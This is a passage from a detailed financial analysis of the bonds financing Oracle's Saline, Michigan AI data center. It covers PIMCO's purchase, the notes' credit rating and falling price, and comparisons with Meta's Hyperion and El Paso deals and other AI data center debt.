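The price PIMCO paid is also uncertain. In *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, 杨 writes that PIMCO bought at a clear discount to the official issue price, but gives no figure. Each cent below the reported price of 98.75 cents on the dollar would have saved PIMCO's clients $100 million on $10 billion of notes. If they paid 97 cents, for example, the issuer received about $13.65 billion in all, instead of $13.825 billion. An anchor investor can also receive its discount as a fee, which would have much the same effect.

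After pricing, the buyers had agreed to the terms but hadn't yet paid. The companies said on April 24 that closing still depended on customary conditions, which usually include signed contracts and legal opinions. The transaction closed four business days later.

### Why PIMCO needs banks to resell

PIMCO has no broker-dealer license, which US firms generally need to trade securities for customers or distribute new ones as a business. It can sell bonds that its funds own, but it relies on banks to find buyers for the portions of a deal it doesn't keep. Its competitor Apollo typically sells outside investors about half of the debt it underwrites and earns fees for doing so, Advisor Perspectives reports. If too few investors buy, Apollo can be left with more debt than it wanted.

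PIMCO's approach avoids some of that risk at the time of the sale, because the banks have to place the rest of the bonds. But if PIMCO later wants to reduce a $10 billion position, it will need dealers willing to handle very large trades, and they may be reluctant when prices are falling or when they already hold plenty of Oracle debt.

By late October 2026, PIMCO had cut its position by about half, according to 杨, who cites regulatory filings. The timing is unclear, since Bloomberg still put the holding at about $10 billion in July. Such filings usually cover public funds but not private client accounts, so the total reduction could be different. If PIMCO did sell half of everything it bought, it sold about $5 billion of notes to other investors, more than the banks sold to all the other buyers in April.

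## The credit rating, the 7.5% rate and the price since the sale

KBRA gave the notes an investment-grade rating of BBB, but buyers wanted a 7.5% coupon. By late October 2026 the notes had fallen to about 88 cents on the dollar, although there were no reports of a missed payment.

### What the BBB rating means

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. KBRA's scale starts at AAA, and ratings of BBB- or higher are investment grade. Anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. The notes' BBB rating is one step, or notch, above the bottom of investment grade, so a two-notch cut would make them junk.

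KBRA scored the project as "Strong". It based the rating mainly on leases that favor the landlord, repayment that doesn't depend on lease renewal, construction risks it judged manageable, and average coverage of 1.14.

KBRA lists the events that could change the rating:

| Event | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Oracle's credit improves once the campus is operating | Upgrade |
| Construction falls behind schedule | Downgrade |
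| A weaker builder replaces Walbridge | Downgrade |
| The collateral shrinks and coverage falls below the forecast | Downgrade |
| Oracle's credit deteriorates | Downgrade |

KBRA considers an upgrade unlikely during construction. Until about 2028, then, the rating will probably either stay where it is or fall.

### How Oracle's credit affects the rating

The issuer has one tenant, Oracle, so its notes can't be much safer than Oracle's promise to pay. In April S&P rated Oracle BBB, the same grade KBRA gave the notes. Both S&P and Moody's rated Oracle investment grade but had negative outlooks, meaning a downgrade was a real possibility, according to Bulios' *A record $14 billion debt bet*.

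S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- in July, with a stable outlook, as Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reported. Besides Oracle's spending and its reliance on OpenAI, S&P was concerned about an uncertain path to profit and a fast-changing, competitive industry, according to 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026). Oracle's main rivals are rated much higher. Quirke lists Microsoft at AAA, Alphabet at AA+ and Amazon at AA.

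S&P still rated Oracle BBB- on December 4. If KBRA's rating of the notes hasn't changed either, it is one notch above S&P's rating of Oracle, which pays the rent. One reason may be that KBRA considers Oracle more creditworthy than S&P does. The noteholders also have a claim on the campus, which Oracle's ordinary bondholders lack.

Still, KBRA gives a weaker Oracle as one possible reason for a downgrade. Neither Bloomberg's July article on PIMCO nor 杨's October report on the falling price mentions any action by KBRA since May 1. A downgrade would have been relevant to both, but the lack of any mention doesn't prove that KBRA left the rating unchanged.

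Some critics think S&P has been too generous to Oracle. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepts that agencies should give companies time to prove a new business model but argues that the numbers must also make sense. Dubitsky goes further, arguing that Oracle's ratings are about six notches too high. If either is right, KBRA's rating of the notes is probably too high too.

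### Why investors need a rating, and whether one is enough

US insurers must hold capital against the bonds they own, and the amount depends on each bond's rating. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which coordinates state insurance regulation, recognizes KBRA, so insurers can use its ratings for this purpose. For a life insurer, the basic charge is about 1.5% of the holding for a BBB bond, 2.2% for BBB- and 3.2% for BB+, the highest junk rating. An insurer with $1 billion of the notes would need about $15 million of capital now and $32 million if KBRA cut them to BB+.

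Besides limiting junk debt, some bond funds count ratings only from certain agencies. The main US bond indexes have traditionally used ratings from S&P, Moody's and Fitch. A fund that follows one of these indexes has less reason to buy a bond that only KBRA has rated, which leaves fewer potential buyers when a holder wants to sell.

KBRA appears to be the only agency that has publicly rated the Michigan notes. Critics of single ratings usually object that the borrower chooses and pays the agency. A borrower can engage in ratings shopping, which means asking several agencies for an early opinion and hiring the most favorable one. Investors may never learn what the others thought. There's no evidence that Related Digital and Blackstone did this.

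The objection matters less for PIMCO than for other buyers. PIMCO negotiated the terms itself, so it would have learned little from a second rating. A smaller institution buying a few million dollars of notes depends more on the agency's work.

A second agency's rating would also have depended on Oracle's rent, but investors could have had an earlier warning. If S&P had rated the notes at the same level as Oracle in April, it would probably have downgraded them in July.

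### Why an investment-grade bond paid 7.5%

The rate was high even compared with some junk bonds. Four days after the Michigan sale, a Nevada data center project expected to have Nvidia as its tenant sold junk-rated notes yielding 6.74%, according to Treasury & Risk. Part of the difference is that those notes last only five years and that Nvidia is a much stronger company than Oracle.

Most of the 7.5% rate came from Oracle's own borrowing costs. In April, while PIMCO was still in talks, Oracle's existing bonds due in 2045 traded at 70.2 cents on the dollar and yielded 6.98%, according to BondbloX. At the reported sale price of 98.75, the Michigan notes yielded about 7.65% on the assumed repayment schedule, roughly two-thirds of a percentage point more than Oracle's bonds due the same year.

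The 6.98% can be divided further into the yield on US Treasury bonds and the spread that investors demanded for Oracle's risk. Suppose that long-term Treasuries yielded 4.8% at the time:

| Part of the yield | Percentage points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield | 4.80 | Assumed |
| Oracle's own spread | 2.18 | 6.98 less the assumed Treasury yield |
| Extra for the Michigan project | 0.67 | 7.65 less 6.98 |
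| **Total** | **7.65** | Calculated from the sale price |

A different Treasury yield would change the first two rows but not the third. The third row is also approximate, because Oracle's bond price comes from about two weeks before the sale and the bonds aren't identical. Oracle's 2045 bonds were much cheaper than the Michigan notes, and investors may accept a slightly lower yield on cheaper bonds because they would lose a smaller share of their money in a default with the same recovery. If Oracle defaulted and its creditors recovered 40 cents per dollar of face value, a buyer who had paid 70.2 cents per dollar would get back 57% of the purchase price, while a buyer who had paid 98.75 cents for a bond with the same recovery would get back 41%.

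#### Did investors get the extra point they wanted?

Before the sale, some investors asked for a yield more than one percentage point above that of Oracle's bonds due in 2040, according to AI Directory's summary of the Financial Times report. Bonds due in 2040 are a reasonable comparison because the Michigan notes, which mature in 2045, repay principal gradually. On the assumed schedule, investors get the average dollar of principal back after almost 14 years, in early 2040.

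At a yield of 7.65%, these investors got what they wanted only if Oracle's 2040 bonds yielded less than 6.65%, a third of a point below its 2045 bonds. That's possible, because longer bonds usually yield more, but the final rate may have been slightly lower than they asked for.

PIMCO probably did better than the other buyers, since it bought below the official price. If it paid 97 cents on the dollar, its yield was about 7.9%, or 0.9 points above Oracle's 2045 bonds.

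Bisnow reports that TD Cowen found spreads of up to 450 basis points on Oracle-linked projects in January. Bisnow describes these as above the standard rates for such projects, but TD Cowen more likely meant the full spread over a benchmark. The Michigan notes' spread was about 285 basis points over the assumed Treasury yield. Bank loans use a different benchmark, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the owners seem to have avoided the highest spreads TD Cowen described.

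#### What the project's extra yield pays for

No market price shows how much of the 0.67 points of extra yield compensates investors for each risk. Construction risk probably accounts for a large share. If investors wanted two extra percentage points a year during the 20 months of building, the issuer could give them the same value by paying about 0.4 points more a year over the life of the notes, which is more than half of the extra yield.

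Investors also wanted a higher yield because the sale was large and the notes would be hard to resell. Only large institutions can buy them, and many already held plenty of Oracle debt.

Dependence on one tenant is harder to price. The yield on Oracle's own bonds already reflects the risk that Oracle fails, so investors should want extra yield only for the ways the notes differ from those bonds. If Oracle went bankrupt, the cap on the issuer's claim for lost rent would make the notes riskier than Oracle's bonds, but the claim on the campus would make them safer. These differences partly cancel out, and after construction the notes might even warrant a lower yield than Oracle's bonds if the campus keeps its value.

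### The price since April

The notes first traded around face value, slightly above the sale price, and the OpenAI news of April 28 barely changed their price. By July they had fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar, according to Advisor Perspectives. In late October 杨 put them at about 88, citing Trace, the system that records US bond trades.

The table shows the yields these prices imply under the assumed repayment schedule. It also shows the price of credit default swaps on Oracle, which pay out if the company defaults.

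| Date in 2026 | Price of the notes | Yield | Oracle five-year default swap, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24–28 | 98.75 | 7.65% | 1.77% |
| July | About 95 | 8.1% | 2.12% |
| Late October | About 88 | 9.1% | — |
| November 25 | — | — | 3.56% |
| December 4 | — | — | 3.85% |

Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* gives the July swap price, and 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives the November one. The last figure, a record, comes from BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, which summarizes a Reuters report. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $385,000 a year, up from $177,000 in April.

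Investors often turn these prices into a rough chance of default. If creditors would recover 40% of what they are owed, the formula is:

Yearly chance of default = swap price ÷ (1 − recovery) = 3.85% ÷ 0.60 = 6.4%

Swap prices imply a 28% chance that Oracle defaults within five years, up from 14% in April. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of swaps want to be paid for taking risk as well as for expected losses. Even so, it's much higher than a BBB- rating suggests, since only a few percent of companies with that rating have historically defaulted within five years. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) describes Wall Street as pricing Oracle's debt like junk.

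The price of the notes since November's fall in AI-linked shares is less certain, but Oracle's standing with investors has clearly worsened. On December 4 its shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, and the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds reached 8.47%. In April its bonds with 19 years left had yielded 6.98%. If investors now want a yield one percentage point higher on the Michigan notes than they did in October, the notes would be worth about 82 cents on the dollar.

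### PIMCO's holdings and paper loss

Each one-cent fall in the price reduces the market value of $10 billion of notes by $100 million. At 95 cents, PIMCO's clients had a paper loss of about $375 million compared with the official sale price, meaning that the market value of their notes had fallen but they hadn't sold them.

The July calculation needs correcting because PIMCO paid less than the official price and had sold about half of its notes by late October. The next table shows how much these facts change the result, using 97 as an example of a discounted price.

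| Date and amount held | Loss if PIMCO paid 98.75 | Loss if PIMCO paid 97 |
|---|---|---|
| July, $10 billion at 95 | $375 million | $200 million |
| Late October, $5 billion at 88 | $538 million | $450 million |
| Late October, if PIMCO had sold nothing | $1.08 billion | $900 million |

These figures leave out interest, which came to 3.75 cents per dollar of face value over six months. Including that interest, an ordinary buyer who paid 98.75 in April was down about 7% by the end of October.

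They also leave out PIMCO's gain or loss on the notes it sold. 杨 says the sales were well timed and made at relatively high prices. If PIMCO sold $5 billion of the notes at par, it made $63 million to $150 million, depending on which of the two prices it had paid. But Bloomberg reported in July that PIMCO still held about $10 billion of the notes, and by then they had already fallen to 95. If PIMCO sold half of them at that price, it lost $100 million to $188 million.

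Two explanations are likely. Bloomberg's July figure may have been out of date, in which case PIMCO could have sold earlier near par, or the notes may have recovered for a while in August or September. PIMCO might also have paid less than 97, which would have made a profit easier.

It isn't clear which PIMCO clients bear the loss. Bloomberg named PIMCO's flagship fund as a large holder of Meta's data center debt but said only that PIMCO's Michigan notes were spread "across its funds." US mutual funds publish their holdings only after a delay. A mutual fund has to value the notes at the lower market price every day, while a life insurer can usually keep a performing bond on its books at close to what it paid.

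### Why the price fell

A bond's price can fall for several reasons, and each affects other prices differently.

| Possible cause | What market data would show |
|---|---|
| Higher Treasury yields | Treasuries and other long bonds fall too, while spreads stay about the same |
| Worries about Oracle | Oracle's own bonds fall and its default swaps rise |
| Too much AI debt for sale | Data center bonds fall even when their tenants' credit hasn't changed |
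| Trouble at the Michigan site | The Michigan notes fall much more than Oracle's own bonds |
| A large holder selling | The notes fall when big blocks trade and later recover |

Some of the decline came from rising Treasury yields, which Axios reported in July were raising borrowing costs for everyone. But Treasury yields would have had to rise by almost 1.5 percentage points between April and October to push the notes down to 88 on their own.

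The evidence about Oracle is much stronger. The price of default swaps on its debt rose by 0.35 percentage points between late April and July, while the yield on the notes rose by about 0.45 points from its level at the sale. The comparison is imperfect because the swaps cover five years and the notes last much longer, but worries about Oracle could account for most of the early decline in the notes' price. Axios linked the July jump in swap prices to cheap Chinese AI models, which might make renting out computing capacity less profitable.

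Investors also had more AI debt than they could easily absorb. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) reported in November that the year's borrowing had overwhelmed investors' portfolios and that borrowers had to pay higher rates to find buyers. Other AI bonds fell too. Broadcom's were at about 96 in late October, according to 杨, a much smaller decline than that of the Michigan notes.

PIMCO publishes a more direct measure of the pressure on data center debt. It compares yields on investment-grade bonds backed by data centers with those on ordinary bonds from the same tenants, which removes most of the effect of changes in the tenants' credit. The data center bonds yielded about 1.8 percentage points more in late September and 1.46 points more on November 10, according to 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026).

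The Michigan notes had an equivalent gap of about 0.67 points when the banks sold them. If that gap has since widened to 1.46 points, buyers' reluctance to hold data center debt explains about half of the rise in yield through October. But PIMCO's average covers many tenants besides Oracle, so the Michigan gap could be quite different. Comparing the notes with Oracle's 2045 bonds on the same day would largely settle how wide it is.

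PIMCO expects the gap to narrow further because permit problems and higher costs are slowing construction, which means fewer new bonds. It has an interest in that forecast as one of the largest owners of such debt. A narrower gap wouldn't necessarily raise the price of the Michigan notes, because a rise in Oracle's own borrowing costs could easily outweigh the effect. Oracle's default swaps reached their record more than three weeks after PIMCO's November measurement.

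PIMCO's sales may have pushed the price down too, especially if it sold when investors were much more nervous than in April. It's impossible to separate this effect from the others without a record of individual trades.

Trouble at the site looks like the least likely cause of the selling. Oracle reported progress on the first data hall in the fall, and the main news behind the selling was about Oracle, OpenAI and the wider AI market.

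Unlike these declines, a missed payment would give bondholders the right to act against the issuer, and KBRA would normally cut the rating to default. If interest is due every six months, counting back from the maturity date puts the first payment on September 30. Oracle's rent probably hadn't started by then, so the issuer would have paid from money it already had. A missed payment in 2026 would therefore have pointed to a cash problem at the issuer, even if Oracle was meeting all its obligations.

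## How other AI data center financings divide the risk

The Michigan issuer borrowed from bond investors for 19 years against leases that last about as long. Companies building other AI campuses have borrowed on different terms, and the debts differ most in who loses money if the tenant leaves. Meta, the owner of Facebook, combined short leases with a guarantee. Developers leasing to Oracle took bank loans, and a former cryptocurrency miner sold junk bonds. The big technology companies have also borrowed in their own names.

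### Meta's guarantee at Hyperion

Hyperion is a campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of it and Meta 20% (Meta, 2025). The partners planned to spend about $27 billion on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. A special-purpose company called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). The debt slightly exceeds the planned spending, probably because the borrower owes about $1.8 billion of interest a year and Meta's rent doesn't start until 2029.

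S&P, the only agency to rate the notes, gave them an A+. They yielded 6.58%, which Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street’s hottest new*, described as closer to junk-bond levels. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an anonymous compilation of documents and press reports, adds that the notes repay principal gradually until May 2049 and that their spread over Treasuries was 2.25 percentage points.

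Each of Meta's leases lasts four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta disclosed in its first-quarter 2026 report that the initial leases commit it to $12.31 billion of rent, or about $3.1 billion a year. The total rent is less than half the principal Beignet borrowed. Few investors would lend for more than 23 years against four years of rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee.

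The guarantee applies to each building separately. If Meta does not renew a building's lease and the building's fair value when Meta leaves is below a threshold in the contract, Meta pays the difference in cash. The thresholds total about $28 billion at first and decline over time.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, after its first four years. If the borrower pays only interest until 2029 and then repays the notes in equal installments over 20 years, it will still owe about $24.3 billion. The threshold for 2033 isn't public, so the table uses an assumed $25 billion.

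| Value of the campus in 2033 | Meta pays | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Nothing | $30 billion |
| $20 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |

The total is enough to repay the notes in every row if noteholders are paid first and the threshold stays above the debt. MTS, citing Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, reports that the threshold is above the debt on every date when Meta could leave. With four-year terms, Meta would decide whether to renew after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, which matches the guarantee's coverage of the first 16 years of operations. If Meta renews every time, its rent should continue until about when the last principal is due.

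The noteholders could still lose money despite the guarantee, because Meta owes the payment only if "certain other conditions" are met, and it hasn't published them. It also hasn't said who determines the fair value. If an appraiser valued the campus at $20 billion but no buyer would pay more than $16 billion, Meta's $5 billion payment would bring the total to at most $21 billion, leaving the noteholders more than $3 billion short.

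At Hyperion, Meta can leave early but has to compensate investors if the campus has lost value, a promise called a residual value guarantee. Saline has no such guarantee because Oracle doesn't have the option to leave after four years. Oracle's rent should repay the notes before the leases end, so bondholders depend on the campus's value only if Oracle stops paying. As long as the tenant is solvent, the two arrangements give bondholders similar protection.

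The Michigan and Hyperion deals differ much more if demand for AI computing collapses. Oracle might be unable to pay the rent just when the Michigan campus had lost most of its value. Meta could probably pay for an unwanted campus even if its AI plans failed, because it earned $55 billion from advertising, about 98% of its revenue, in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Its maximum possible loss from the Hyperion venture is $46 billion, including its own investment, the rent and the guarantee.

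#### Why Meta prefers a short lease

Short leases give Meta flexibility. They also keep the debt off its balance sheet, because US accounting rules require a company to count lease renewals only when they are "reasonably certain" and guarantee payments only when they are "probable". Meta says payments under the guarantee aren't probable and has recorded no liability for them.

The rating agencies disagree about this treatment. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an outside appraisal valued the campus well above the threshold of about $28 billion. The campus will cost about $27 billion to build, so S&P is relying on an appraisal well above cost. Moody's analyst David Gonzales told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction." IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) noted that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting but listed it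 as a critical audit matter, a formal warning that it was especially hard to judge.

S&P's analysts considered the project itself fairly risky but gave it a high rating partly because of Meta's guarantee, according to The Information. The guarantee can be valuable to noteholders even if Meta will probably never have to pay. But if the campus lost value and Meta wanted to leave, the guarantee would quickly become a real debt.

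### El Paso: similar terms at a higher price

Meta used the same structure for a campus of about one gigawatt in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds owning 80%. Meta (2026) put the cost at about $14 billion and the guarantee threshold, which declines over time, at about $13 billion. The notes mature in November 2048, according to Proximo's *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026).

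S&P again gave a preliminary A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own, and Fitch expected to assign AA-. The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre* (2026) reports that S&P attributed the difference to "the absence of a direct asset pledge". The borrower is a holding company that owns BlackRock's stake in the venture. The Michigan bondholders have a more direct claim because their borrower owns the campus.

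In July 2026 the banks sold $12.55 billion of the El Paso notes at a yield of 7.534%, almost a percentage point higher than Hyperion's nine months earlier. Higher Treasury yields account for about a third of the increase, and a wider spread accounts for the rest. The spread was 2.875 points, up from the 2.25 points that MTS gives for Hyperion. The increase in the spread costs the borrower about $78 million a year.

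Investors ordered $20 billion of notes, 1.6 times the amount for sale, while the average bond sale in 2026 attracted orders for about four times the amount for sale, according to Advisor Perspectives' *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields* (2026). Alphabet had just raised its spending plans, and Gambale and Barbuscia (2026), in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center*, also mention a surge in oil prices. The main problem was that investors had already bought so much AI debt. The spread narrowed to about 2.6 percentage points in early trading, so the yield was high enough to attract buyers after the sale.

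Meta's stronger credit saved the El Paso borrower little. S&P rated Meta six notches above Oracle, but the Michigan notes, at their reduced price, yielded about 8.1% that month, 0.6 percentage points more than the El Paso debt.

### Bank loans for Oracle's other sites

Banks lent about $38 billion for Oracle's sites in Texas and Wisconsin, and about $18 billion for its New Mexico site, Project Jupiter. These are construction loans, which usually come due within a few years, so the owners face the refinancing risk that Saline's owners avoided.

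Banks slowly sold most of the Texas and Wisconsin debt. In October, SnipVote's *Banks are now trying to offload the AI data center debt* (2026) still described it as unsold after more than six months. That summary looks out of date, since it quotes a price of 1.51% for Oracle default swaps, which is lower than the April price.

The New Mexico loan is in more trouble. In September, banks including Santander and Jefferies privately quoted it at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, according to 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压*, a Chinese news item. At those prices, the lenders' paper loss was $1.6 billion to $2 billion. 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, another Chinese summary, cites the Financial Times as reporting that the banks had to keep more Oracle-related debt than planned.

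The summaries explain the discount differently. 高 emphasizes Oracle's borrowing and weaker credit rating, while 钛媒体's headline attributes the discount to local opposition. The size of the discount supports the local explanation. If the loan has three years left, a buyer at 90 cents on the dollar earns about four percentage points a year more than a buyer at par. The Michigan notes depend on the same tenant, but their fall to 88 cents by late October raised their yield by only about 1.5 points. Oracle's credit alone probably can't explain such a large difference. Rising interest rates shouldn't have reduced this loan's value much either, because banks usually charge a floating rate on construction loans.

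Local opposition had already delayed the site. In the summer, New Mexico's land commissioner rejected part of the plans. Peck (2026) reported on September 25, in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, that Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, which reserved a right to delay payments because of events outside Oracle's control. The notice didn't cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule.

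Peck suggests the notice should give some comfort to investors in the technology companies' bonds, because it shows that these companies can resist paying for unfinished data centers. It is bad news for the banks financing those data centers, because any rent that Oracle keeps is money the developer can't use to repay its loan.

The same conflict could arise in Michigan. KBRA doesn't say whether the Saline leases contain a force majeure clause. If they do, Oracle might be able to postpone rent after a serious delay, despite the fixed start date. The Michigan project has had fewer delays than Project Jupiter, so Oracle has less reason to try.

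*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that an unidentified seller offered about $500 million of data center loans in early November, including a piece of debt tied to the site of Oracle's notice. The bids would show the loan's value better than the banks' private quotes, because a bidder would have to pay the amount it bid.

### Why a junk-rated developer could borrow for less

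In June 2026 Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner, offered $810 million of junk bonds at about 6.25% to finish a 100-megawatt data center in West Texas. Amazon will lease the data center for 15 years, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. The bonds' yield was about 1.4 percentage points lower than the yield on the investment-grade Michigan notes in April.

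Much of the difference comes from the tenant. White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom* says buyers of these bonds are "effectively underwriting the credit quality of the underlying tenant". S&P rates Amazon AA, six notches above Oracle's rating in April. Cipher's junk rating reflects its small size and short record in this business, but once the building is finished, bondholders depend mostly on Amazon's rent.

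Cipher also probably borrowed for a much shorter time. Junk bonds usually last five to eight years, and investors normally accept lower yields on shorter bonds. Cipher may have to refinance when its bonds come due, but if they last five years, about ten years will remain on Amazon's lease. That should attract new lenders unless interest rates have risen sharply or Amazon has a reason to end the lease.

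Cipher's bonds also come to less per megawatt, about $8 million compared with $14 million at Saline. The comparison is rough because developers count megawatts in different ways. If Cipher has no other debt on the site, its bondholders could recover their money at a much lower sale price per megawatt. It would also be easier to find a buyer at $810 million than at $14 billion.

Junk bonds for data centers often give investors extra control over the cash. In a lockbox arrangement, the tenant pays rent into an account controlled by a trustee, who pays the bondholders before the developer. Some developers must also offer to buy back bonds with half of any surplus cash before paying dividends. Sometimes a stronger company supports the tenant. Google agreed to cover the rent of Fluidstack, a small cloud company, at two Indiana data centers financed with $5.7 billion of junk bonds. White & Case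 doesn't say which of these protections Cipher's bonds have.

Cipher's bonds may still be no safer than the Michigan notes in some respects. A small developer may struggle to pay for a large cost overrun, and refinancing could fail in a bad market. David Forgash, who leads PIMCO's investments in junk-rated debt, urged caution about data center bonds in Bloomberg's *Pimco Says Junk Debt for Data Centers Diverging Into Two Markets* (2026). He said these bonds had grown from nothing to about 4% of the junk market in a year and could reach 10% within two years.

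### Lending to the technology companies directly

An investor who buys a technology company's own bonds doesn't depend on any one data center for repayment. If Meta abandoned a data center, it would still owe its bondholders every payment, and they would have a claim on the whole company. But these bonds are usually not backed by collateral.

Investors have been more willing to buy this debt than project bonds. Six days after the Michigan sale, Meta sold $25 billion of bonds and received $96 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026). Orders were 3.8 times the amount for sale, more than double the ratio at El Paso. Still, Meta paid higher spreads on nearly all the bonds than it had the previous October, when it received $125 billion of orders for $30 billion of bonds.

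Investors who already held Meta's bonds had also lost some money on paper. Meta's long-term notes were worth about 95% of their book value at the end of March 2026, down from 97% three months earlier. Oracle's bonds due in 2055 traded at only 77 cents on the dollar in September, according to Peck, although part of that discount comes from their long maturity and fixed interest rate.

Meta and Oracle both borrow on their own balance sheets and also use data centers financed with other companies' debt. Oracle raised about $43 billion of debt in its last fiscal year, but it also relies on Saline, Project Jupiter and other leased campuses that were built with someone else's debt. Meta owed almost $59 billion on its own bonds even before the April sale. Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) overstates the difference by presenting the two as opposites, with Meta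 using project companies and Oracle borrowing openly on its own balance sheet.

### The terms compared

The banks haven't published the maturities, ratings or interest rates of the Oracle construction loans.

| Debt | Borrower | Tenant | Maturity | Rating at sale | Yield | Who loses if the tenant leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, $14 billion | Special-purpose company | Oracle | 2045 | BBB | About 7.65% at sale | Oracle, which still owes rent. If it goes bankrupt, the owners and then the bondholders |
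| Hyperion, $27.3 billion | Special-purpose company | Meta | 2049 | A+ | 6.58% at sale | Meta, up to the guarantee threshold |
| El Paso, $12.55 billion | Special-purpose company | Meta | 2048 | A+ and AA- | 7.53% at sale | Meta, up to the guarantee threshold |
| Texas and Wisconsin, about $38 billion | Companies developing the sites | Oracle | Probably a few years | Not published | Not published | The owners and then the lenders, if Oracle can't or needn't pay |
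| New Mexico, about $18 billion | Companies developing the site | Oracle | Probably a few years | Not published | Not published. Quoted at 89–91 cents in September | The owners and then the lenders, if Oracle can't or needn't pay |
| Cipher, $810 million | Developer | Amazon | Probably 5 to 8 years | Junk | About 6.25% offered | Cipher and then its bondholders, after any claim on Amazon |
| Oracle's own bonds | Oracle | None needed | 2045 | BBB in April 2026 | 6.98% in April 2026 | Oracle. Its bondholders lose only if it defaults |

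The yields don't follow the ratings closely because the bonds were sold in different months and have different maturities. Saline's borrower paid a high rate mainly because its tenant was relatively weak and its debt was very long-term. The Meta projects also had long-term debt but a stronger tenant, while Cipher had a strong tenant and probably a much shorter bond.

### Do bond investors now set the terms?

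PIMCO got the debt structure it wanted at Saline, which is good evidence that large bond investors have taken over some of the banks' power. Advisor Perspectives reports that PIMCO also secured Meta's guarantee at Hyperion. Barclays analyst Andrew Keches said that a large investor who can influence the documents can "create the exact security you want".

PIMCO's purchases were certainly large enough to give it influence. Greenberg Traurig (2025), its law firm, says PIMCO funds were the biggest buyer at Hyperion, and MTS puts their share at about $18 billion. With the reported $10 billion at Saline, PIMCO would have bought about two-thirds of the notes in the two deals. (Advisor Perspectives describes one fund's holding of more than $4 billion as about 15% of PIMCO's exposure to Hyperion. That would mean PIMCO held practically the whole issue, which is impossible because BlackRock bought more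 than $3 billion. The 15% is probably the fund's share of all the notes.)

Many banks had already reached their lending limits, and Capacity cites estimates that AI-related debt is growing by roughly $100 billion a quarter. JPMorgan expects investment-grade bond investors to supply more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, or about $420 billion a year. It expects another $350 billion from junk bonds and loans to lower-rated companies. White & Case counts $26.6 billion of junk bonds for US AI infrastructure in the first four months of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

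Borrowers with other options still set many of the terms. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported in early September that Meta had agreed to the guarantee, which fueled "a heated bidding war" among lenders. PIMCO may have negotiated the guarantee's details, but Meta apparently used it to attract competing offers. Meta also got the four-year leases and the accounting treatment it wanted.

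At El Paso, investors got a much higher yield but little change to the structure of the contract. Related Digital was in a weaker position at Saline.

Banks also remain important. Their loans for Oracle's Texas, Wisconsin and New Mexico sites total $56 billion, slightly more than all the notes sold for Saline, Hyperion and El Paso, and PIMCO needs them to distribute bonds it doesn't keep. Bond investors can dictate terms when a borrower needs more long-term money than banks will lend and has few other buyers for its bonds. This happened in Michigan, but Meta had enough competing lenders to avoid it.

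### Does the debt outlast the equipment?

Critics also argue that investors are making loans of 20 years or more for equipment that will soon be obsolete. Capacity puts the useful life of AI chips at three to five years and describes the gap between that and the loan terms as a risk for the whole sector. IFR reports that initial data center leases used to last 10 to 15 years, but fear of chips becoming obsolete and doubts about AI's profitability have cut some to four years.

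These bonds mostly don't pay for chips, so comparing a 19-year bond with a five-year chip mixes up two separate investments. Meta's budgets for Hyperion and El Paso cover buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. At Saline, Oracle is buying the roughly $40 billion of computers itself, and they aren't part of the bondholders' collateral.

Meta recorded $4.4 billion of depreciation on servers and network equipment in the first quarter of 2026, which implies an average life of a little under six years. The same calculation gives about 16 years for its other depreciating property, which is mostly buildings. That is closer to the length of the bonds, and many data center buildings last considerably longer.

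But a building can also become outdated. Newer chips often need more power in each rack and different cooling, so a hall designed for today's computers may need expensive changes in the 2030s. Oracle would pay for those changes under the Saline leases while it stayed. If it left, a new tenant would probably demand a lower rent or ask the landlord to pay for the changes.

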